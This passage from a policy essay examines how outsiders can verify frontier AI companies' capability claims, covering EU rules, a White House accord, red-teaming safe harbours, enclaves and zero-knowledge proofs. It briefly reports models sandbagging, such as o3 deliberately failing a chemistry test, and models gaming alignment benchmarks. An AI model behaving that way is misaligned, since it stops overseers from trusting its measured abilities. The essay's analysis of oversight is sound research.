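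Independent researchers would find this useful, but the full report goes only to the AI Office. The company must normally provide it by launch, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The public may get much less. Under an example framework that METR (2025) drew up from the Code, a company would publish summaries of model reports only "as necessary".

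The Code does more for researchers who want to test models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless it is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators can have academic or professional expertise, and their access can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. A company has to explain its choice of outside evaluator to the AI Office or justify not using one.

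Signatories have also agreed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after launch and to publish the criteria for judging their applications. Of all the provisions in these laws and agreements, this comes closest to giving outside researchers open access. But the company judges the applications, and it can decide that two or three evaluators are enough.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and require the provider to give them access through an API or to the source code.

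An academic appointed in this way could check a capability claim even if the developer objected, which nobody can do under a voluntary agreement. But very few academics will be appointed, and they will have to keep the company's secrets. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so these powers may be difficult to use on a model that a company keeps internal.

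### What the White House Accord leaves out

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the document that Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
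- An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

The auditor's job is narrower than it may sound. An auditor could find that a company runs all its tests on schedule and has excellent alarms without asking whether the tests are any good. METR's most important criticisms of Anthropic concerned the reasoning behind its threshold judgements, and the accord doesn't clearly provide for anyone to review that reasoning.

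The reported text does not require publication of an auditor's findings, or even the auditor's name. The companies said the four layers would give the public confidence, but each company's audit reports go to its own directors. A board committee can be useful, since directors can overrule executives who want to launch too soon, but it can't help an academic who wants to know whether the audit was thorough.

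On 3 December the six companies agreed to a schedule with the administration's AI task force. Musk had signed the accord for xAI, but the schedule names SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will implement the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

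Stan points out that the schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 could hold its board meeting a month later. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, so the first board reviews will probably rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigor. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. Under the accord, a consultancy could help design a company's controls and then audit them.

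The accord states no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law later might make sense, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). For now, California's SB 53 may be the nearest thing to enforcement. A company that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk might break the state's ban on misleading statements.

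### A legal right to platform data

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulator decides which researchers get access to non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request this data to study serious risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health, and whether a company's measures against those risks work. For example, they might request data on how a platform recommends posts or what its moderators removed.

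To qualify, a researcher must belong to a university or other research organization and be independent of commercial interests. The researcher must also disclose who funds the project, show that the project needs the data, explain how the team will keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, decides whether to approve the application. For many large platforms that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing the data would create serious risks for security or confidential information. If it asks for a change, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.

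When the British MP Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, the company refused. Under a similar rule for AI, it would have had to propose another way to share the evidence, and a regulator would have decided whether the alternative was good enough.

The DSA applied in full from February 2024, but researchers could not use its right of access to non-public data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, 20 months later. They have had a separate right to publicly accessible data for longer, but platforms have often obstructed it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several violations, including terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data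 automatically.

AI researchers would probably face similar resistance if they got a similar right. The X case also suggests that enforcing the right would require large fines and a regulator willing to spend years on a case.

The comparison between online platforms and AI companies works best for records. An AI company already holds survey answers, test logs and benchmark scores, and a regulator could order it to share them much as it orders a platform to share moderation data. Testing a model is harder to arrange because the researcher needs computing power, probably a version of the model without safeguards, and enough skill to bring out what the model can do. A company could comply with an order to provide the model and still give so little help that the test found nothing.

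A stolen model could also do more harm than leaked user data, because it could help criminals attack thousands of targets. The duty to publish results would need exceptions too, because a study proving that a model could design a weapon might include the design.

The timing of Article 40 is another problem. It covers services that already have millions of users, and an internal model may have none outside the company. The process is also slow for models that companies replace within months. METR tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November Anthropic had released two successors. A dispute over a single request can take 30 days, not counting the time a coordinator needs to vet the researcher, whereas METR's whole test of Mythos 5.1 took ten business days. A right to test models would therefore work better if a regulator approved researchers before anyone knew which model they would examine.

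### Testing without permission

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer and no regulator to help them. They use ordinary accounts under terms of service that may forbid the tests they want to run. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures, which researchers have to try to do to check whether those measures work. Automated filters can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks a hundred questions about pathogens from a would-be attacker, so the company may suspend the researcher's account halfway through a test.

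In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the threat of suspension or legal action discourages useful research. For example, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether its image generator would reproduce frames from famous films, and banned him again when he opened new accounts.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with legal and technical protections. Companies would promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and followed rules for reporting flaws, and would also protect those people's accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and people who lost an account could appeal through a fair process.

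Protection from account closure matters at least as much as protection from lawsuits, because a company can stop most research by closing an account without going to court. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which the exemption wouldn't have changed.

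Companies understandably object that criminals would claim to be researchers if that let them avoid suspension. Having universities vet researchers would solve much of this problem, but it would exclude skilled people without an institution. Reviewing suspensions afterwards would be fairer to those people, but it would be slower and the company would need staff to do it.

A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes standard flaw reports, programs at each developer that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect the people who submit them, and a shared center to forward reports. The center would help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and a researcher may not know whom to tell.

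Several developers run bounty programs that pay people who report flaws and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. But some of these programs restrict what testers can publish. In 2025, OpenAI offered invited testers $25,000 for a single method that would defeat all its biology safeguards, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The program helps OpenAI fix flaws without helping the public judge the company's claims.

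Signatories to the EU's Code promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing models or publishing findings, which covers lawsuits and account suspensions. They also agree not to train models on the evaluators' tests without permission, so private test questions are more likely to stay useful.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, under which the company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the danger. No such limit applied when Anthropic could veto METR's reviews.

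As written, however, the promise seems to protect only the evaluators a company has accepted. If an academic with an ordinary account showed that a model can do something its developer said it couldn't, the developer could still close the account before anyone repeated the test.

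## Proving a test result without revealing the model

Developers keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, secret because anyone who copied them would have the model. Evaluators also keep their questions secret, since a developer that saw them could train on them, even by accident. In an ordinary test, one side must trust the other with its secret. Cryptography and secure hardware can reduce that risk. A commitment fixes a secret statement so that nobody can change it later. Secure hardware can run a test while hiding each side's files from the other. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model gave particular answers without revealing the model.

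### Committing to a claim in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a statement now and the statement itself later.

Suppose a developer's internal model reaches a capability milestone and the developer doesn't want to tell its rivals yet. The developer writes, "On 5 December 2026 our internal model K first met our High threshold for AI self-improvement." It adds a long random number, hashes the whole text with SHA3-512, a standard hash function, and posts the 128-character result. In June it publishes the sentence and the number. Readers who hash them and get the same result know that the developer had written that sentence by the day the hash appeared.

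The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival that knew the form of the sentence could try every combination of 365 dates, 20 model names and 10 thresholds. That makes only 73,000 sentences, which a laptop can hash in under a second.

However, the hash would still match if the sentence were false. The model might have met the threshold in September, or not at all. The developer could also post hashes of two contradictory statements on the same day, that the model had met the threshold and that it hadn't, and later reveal only the more convenient one. To prevent this, outsiders would need a complete list of the developer's commitments and a rule requiring the developer to reveal every statement by a set date.

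Anthropic posts a list of hashes for software flaws that its models find. On 2 November 2026 it contained 7,349 hashes, each covering the details of one finding. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries but leaves their hashes on the list, which makes selective revealing easier to notice. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. Anyone who wants to prove the date needs an independent copy of the list, such as one in a web archive.

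Commitments take almost no effort, and they could make existing rules easier to enforce. For example, if a developer published a hash of the unredacted safety documents that California's SB 53 requires it to keep, an investigator could later confirm that nobody had edited them since.

### Running a hidden test on secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign an attestation, a record of the exact software in the enclave. Outsiders can check the signature and the software before they send anything in.

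In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to run safety tests inside enclaves. The developer encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and marking code, so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. The enclave's attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and goes into a public log. The developer could also serve the model from an enclave, so that customers could confirm that their replies came from the audited model.

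The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on enclaves in Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, and they had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
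|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU, mostly because the enclave had no GPU. The enclave itself multiplied the cost by only 2.2. Other enclaves can include a GPU, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts their computing overhead below 5%.

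The accuracy figures are a bigger concern for safety tests, because even a genuine attestation of the 51.4% would understate what the full model can do. In this design, an enclave can certify that the developer made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two are equally capable.

The non-profit OpenMined organized an early trial of GPU enclaves with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that both sides used stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2, an old model, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced UK AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

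A test with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. One was AVERI, a research institute whose staff include Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, brought its own prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

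But the testers still had to trust Google heavily. An enclave's guarantees normally hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break them. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code that ran the model, because replacing it with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, but a tester who suspected Google of deliberately taking the questions would want another company's cloud and attestation service.

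Enclaves can also have unintended flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an audit of enclaves that process WhatsApp messages. The audit found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This would make it harder to fake a score, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk of theft, since one broken enclave could leak them.

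Model size is another obstacle. The Google pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Google and its partners plan to try enclaves that span many machines. After the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster might reveal secrets about the model.

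### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof requires outsiders to trust the mathematics and the proof software, but not a chip maker or a cloud provider. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and converts the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations. It then runs the model on a test question. Its software uses the secret weights and the intermediate steps to produce a proof that a model with that hash gave the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer repeats this for every question, and readers can mark the answers themselves. To keep the answers private too, the developer can add a proof of the total score.

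*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on small models. Creating a proof took 3 seconds for an image classifier with about 20,000 parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, it took 46 minutes per token and required a 219-gigabyte file, although checking the proof took less than 3 seconds. At that speed, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken 32 days if the developer did them one after another.

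Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, another system from 2024. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, and in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compared it with his own system.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time per proof | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
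| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

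FlashProve's default suits multiple-choice tests. It could prove 1,000 one-token answers in about 2.6 hours on one GPU. A model that reasons before answering needs a proof of the whole reply. With Sable, 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens would take about 26 hours and cost $64. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is twenty such tests.

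Proving the results of long tests on the strongest models is not yet practical. Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it. ARC Prize's cheapest listed run of GPT-6 Astra cost $17,332, so a proved version might cost more than $1.2 million. UK AISI has let models use up to 100 million tokens in a cybersecurity test, whereas Solberg's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens. A proof of the model's arithmetic also wouldn't show that the simulated network in such a test had worked properly.

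Checking only part of the computation takes less computing power. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves a random selection of a model's layers, the stages through which it processes text, and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. If the system checked eight of them, it would almost certainly detect that a developer had substituted a completely different model, but it would miss a change to a single layer 90% of the time.

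The proved model also differs slightly from the ordinary one. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the hardware, so proof systems use a version that calculates exactly with whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge benchmark. That is close enough for many purposes, but not for determining whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

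Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve mainly as a way for customers to check which model answered them. They wouldn't need a proof for every reply. South and colleagues suggested that a provider could answer immediately and supply proofs later for replies that customers challenge. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, customers who challenged 100 random replies would have a 99.4% chance of catching it.

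### What a proved score leaves open

South and colleagues acknowledged that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." A proof of a FrontierMath score would have stayed valid even after Epoch AI found errors in many of the problems. Some claims don't come from a computation, such as those based on Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. A hash could have locked in the first answers before the company followed up, but no proof could show that the employees had understood the question or judged the model correctly.

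A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could use a weak harness or test a version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, and then produce a valid proof of the score. It could also try 20 configurations and prove only the lowest score. Committing to the model, harness and budget in advance would prevent this selection, but outsiders would still have to judge whether the chosen setup was strong enough. The model might also fail deliberately, as OpenAI's o3 did on a chemistry test, and a proof would have shown only that o3 gave those wrong answers.

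It is even harder to show that the tested model is the one a developer uses internally. Customers can challenge the replies they receive, but outsiders don't receive the replies that a company's own researchers get. The company could run the tested model in enclaves and still have a stronger one on machines it hasn't disclosed. A proof that links an answer to one model can't rule out another. Somebody looking for an undisclosed model would have to examine how the company uses its computing power and talk to its staff.

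## Full publication compared with vetted access

A developer could let a few chosen people look for undisclosed models and test its claims, or it could publish enough for anyone to try. One argument for publication is that outsiders can check a developer's claims *only* if its disclosures are public. It has three premises:

1. A checker must know that the claim exists.
2. A checker must be able to reach the evidence.
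3. A chosen few can't replace everyone else, because they are too few or too dependent on the developer.

A developer can tell METR about a model and share the evidence without publishing anything. Whether verification requires full publication therefore depends mostly on whether a few selected researchers can verify the developer's claims well enough.

### Knowing that a claim exists

Testers sometimes find important things that no developer has announced. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and learned that the model had affected real organizations, without starting from a claim by Anthropic. An embedded team might also find a new internal model before the company mentions it publicly.

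But only people with access can make such discoveries, and everyone else has to wait for the developer to disclose them. A public announcement also helps people notice when nobody is checking the developer's claims. After OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that a model had a Critical cybersecurity ability, any journalist could ask which safety organizations were testing it. If OpenAI had told only those organizations and then cancelled the tests, few people would have known to ask.

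A stricter rule than Kokotajlo and Ball's could require a dated public notice of every threshold judgement, including a judgement that a model is below the threshold. Rivals would learn roughly when a company had a new model, but little about how it worked.

### Reaching the evidence

Publishing results for an unreleased model does not let outsiders run it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's progress. 机器之心 (2026) notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model's overall ability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders would need special access to rerun the tests behind that score.

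Outsiders can still learn something from the charts, which show pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI had published its own loss curve on 22 November. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured abilities haven't accelerated nearly as much. Researchers disagree about why, but they can now examine the same data.

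Such data are also easy to misread. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. Someone with only the loss curve would have seen almost no progress. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so a lower figure at one company doesn't show that its model is better.

When developers publish less, outside researchers sometimes have to use made-up figures in their analyses. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) examined whether AI could rapidly improve itself through better algorithms alone. The answer depends partly on how much more a new technique helps in a large training run than in a small one. In his example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient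 at a large one. He warned that he had made up all such figures and asked AI companies to publish the real data.

The need for evidence is a better reason to publish test results and methods than to publish announcements alone. If a model is unreleased, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test even with the published results and methods.

### Guessing how much computing power Claude used

Outsiders often estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer manages to use, and the length of the training run. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of full speed for three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

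50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,900,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

An outsider who knows how many chips a company has must still guess how many of them trained a particular model, and for how long. If the company used half as many chips as the outsider assumed, for half as long, the estimate of training compute would be four times too high.

Kaplan wrote in his December post that public estimates for Claude had usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

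The disclosure surprised some careful outsiders. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about it, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thought it might have taken about half as many chips as he had assumed. He also noted that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

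Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic corrected after he published a piece about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company told him that it wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He could not have found this out beforehand, and other writers with wrong estimates may never have heard from the company.

The error matters because 10²⁶ operations is the threshold in California's SB 53. If Anthropic's statement is right, most of this year's Claude models fall below it, including some that the law's supporters would surely have wanted to cover. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged the threshold could miss strong models. Since June, the company has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵.

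This is good evidence that outsiders lack important facts, but the evidence that they were wrong comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to look efficient. Also, "most" is not a figure for any particular model. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the company isn't using the disclosure to escape regulation. METR saw data on training compute during its autumn assessment and might be able to confirm the statement. An auditor with access to the computing logs could determine whether it is true without publishing them.

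### Whether a chosen few are enough

Brundage and colleagues doubt that publicity alone is enough, and think auditors can do much that the public can't. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. A shareholder doesn't need to read every invoice if a competent auditor has checked the accounts.

They add that public information about AI rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. An auditor can look for the missing results. If some information is too sensitive for the whole audit team, a few members could read it at the company's offices, or an AI system could summarize it. The board, executives, and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

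The comparison with financial auditing is weakest where experts don't agree on how to measure the risk. In her September essay, Cotra worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too soon. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk, and no one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. An auditor who approves such a safety claim is giving an expert opinion that another expert may reasonably dispute.

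METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic soon met such a disagreement. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the true share was below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, he reasoned, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In one version of his model, the pace of software progress is proportional to

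labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Progress doubles if both inputs double but rises by 46% if only labor doubles, so crediting AI labor with the whole gain would be a mistake. Tadepalli could make this argument because METR had published its conclusion, but he couldn't see the redacted evidence behind it.

More readers can also make up for a lower chance that any one of them spots a problem. Suppose three vetted evaluators each have a 40% chance of finding a flaw in a developer's argument. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If 100 outsiders read a heavily redacted report and each has a 1% chance, the combined chance is 63%. If seeing more of the evidence raised each outsider's chance to 5%, which it might, the combined chance would be over 99%. These numbers are invented, and real readers are not fully independent because they often make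 the same mistakes. But the example shows why a crowd is most useful when it can see the evidence, and why a small team with access may do better if the evidence can't be published.

Safeguards could make a small team less dependent on developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Such rules wouldn't quickly create many more qualified evaluators.

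Vetted reviewers can check some claims without publication, but publication has a real advantage for the hardest judgements. One honest auditor with the right logs can establish how much computing power a company used. For a disputed judgement about risk, a wider scientific argument is much more valuable, and a vetted team can't replace it.

### Making almost all AI research public

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a much more radical form of publication. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its plan, which appeared in July 2026, as a call to slow research, make AI labs more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. In it, the United States and China jointly regulate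 AI and check each other's compliance.

The authors' preferred design is "total research transparency", which separates the computers that develop AI from those that serve customers. Research data centers would sort their information into three databases:

- An opaque internal database would hold the model weights, some training data and other sensitive information. No human could read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
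- A transparent internal database would hold nearly everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' chains of thought.
- A public database would record all the information that went into or out of the research centers. Anyone could ask for material from the transparent internal database, and whatever came out would become public.

Members of the public could also buy computing time in these centers and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as a frontier developer's researchers. This would answer the objection that a published milestone can't be rerun, because an academic could test an unreleased model without having its weights.

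To make theft harder, the centers would limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. The limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because a thief who used all the capacity could copy out a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in about 12 days. But everybody could see what was leaving, so the thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research.

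Under the "filtered transparency" alternative, researchers would work inside a physical security boundary, where American and Chinese auditors could examine their work. The public would read reports, perhaps redacted, that both governments had approved. Researchers would take ideas with them when they went home. A stricter design, "algorithmic security", would keep researchers and auditors on site and stop them from communicating with anyone outside. Customers could use finished models in all three designs.

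The team made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. The last column applies those guesses to a project that is two years behind:

| Design | What outsiders can see | Estimated leak | Progress gained, out of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, plus experiments on unreleased models | 67% | 16 months |
| Filtered transparency | Finished models and approved reports | 47% | 11 months |
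| Algorithmic security | Finished models and very little else | 14% | 3 months |

On these estimates, complete openness would give the secret project only about five months more than filtering would, because people already carry many ideas out in their heads. The research organization RAND also considers algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights, since they can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. Plan A says that its writers aren't security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

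Some people favor full publication mainly because they think bad regulation is a bigger danger than secret projects. If only companies and a few officials can see the evidence, the government has to ask the companies' own staff whether a model is safe. Rival companies would be tougher critics, but they might all resist a rule that hurt the whole industry. Public evidence would let academics and others write their own risk analyses, which officials could compare. A company would also find it harder to break an agreement, since it couldn't predict how thousands of strangers might analyze its published logs.

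In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) gave a further reason for full publication, drawn from her work on METR's Frontier Risk Report. Outsiders wouldn't have to decide in advance which facts might be relevant. They could also object when a company followed the wording of a safety rule but defeated its purpose, and she thought researchers at rival companies would be especially good at this.

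The AI Futures Project concedes that published algorithms would probably reach secret projects, and that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. It also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. This would undermine the plan, which depends on people looking for bad news. Requiring certain tests would help, as would the public's right to run its own.

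The plan limits the damage from leaks by restricting the development of new algorithms and controlling chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The rest might be enough for a dangerous project if Anthropic's recent models really needed so little computing power. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

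A commenter on backslashN's post concluded that secret projects would be easier than the team had assumed, so the slowdown couldn't last as long. Nesov was less sure, since the most dangerous abilities may still require much more computing power. Before Anthropic's disclosure, the team had written in *additional research for plan a* that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remained substantially uncertain. The new figures make the leaks look more dangerous, though a secret project would have to do more than train one model.

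### Misuse, theft and rivals

Developers' objections to publication also apply to much more modest proposals. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) lists the usual ones, including harm to innovation, trade secrets, privacy, national security and public safety. For capability claims, the main worries are that criminals will misuse the evidence, thieves will steal the model or competitors will copy the research.

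Worry about misuse is strongest for biology and cybersecurity tests, where a full transcript might contain instructions for an attack. Vetted experts can check the dangerous part, while the developer publishes the score and the other details STREAM recommends.

Developers can usually publish evidence without publishing the weights, so theft is a weaker objection to ordinary disclosure. Details of a company's computer security should stay secret. Vetted access also carries some risk, since every evaluator with a special account or confidential files is another target for thieves.

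The hardest problem with full publication is that it helps rivals. RAND warns that stolen or leaked algorithms could save an adversary years of work. The AI Futures team replies that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if everyone saw each improvement immediately. But this works only if the main competitors open up together. If one company published its methods alone, it would give away its lead, and the others could use its work while keeping theirs secret. A company therefore can't sensibly adopt total research transparency by itself. It would take an agreement between governments with the power to enforce it.

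Companies can publish much more than they do without publishing everything. According to 机器之心, frontier developers had long treated pretraining loss curves as some of their most sensitive secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic then published theirs within two weeks of each other. IT之家 reports that McCandlish admitted that disclosing training compute had a competitive downside, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. What a company calls confidential depends partly on how much it wants the public to know, so an evaluator shouldn't accept the label without question.

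Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed something narrower. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) suggests that companies log every use of their computing power, have auditors check the logs and publish a summary. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Readers would have to trust the auditors, but rivals would learn only how the company divided its computing power between broad categories of work.

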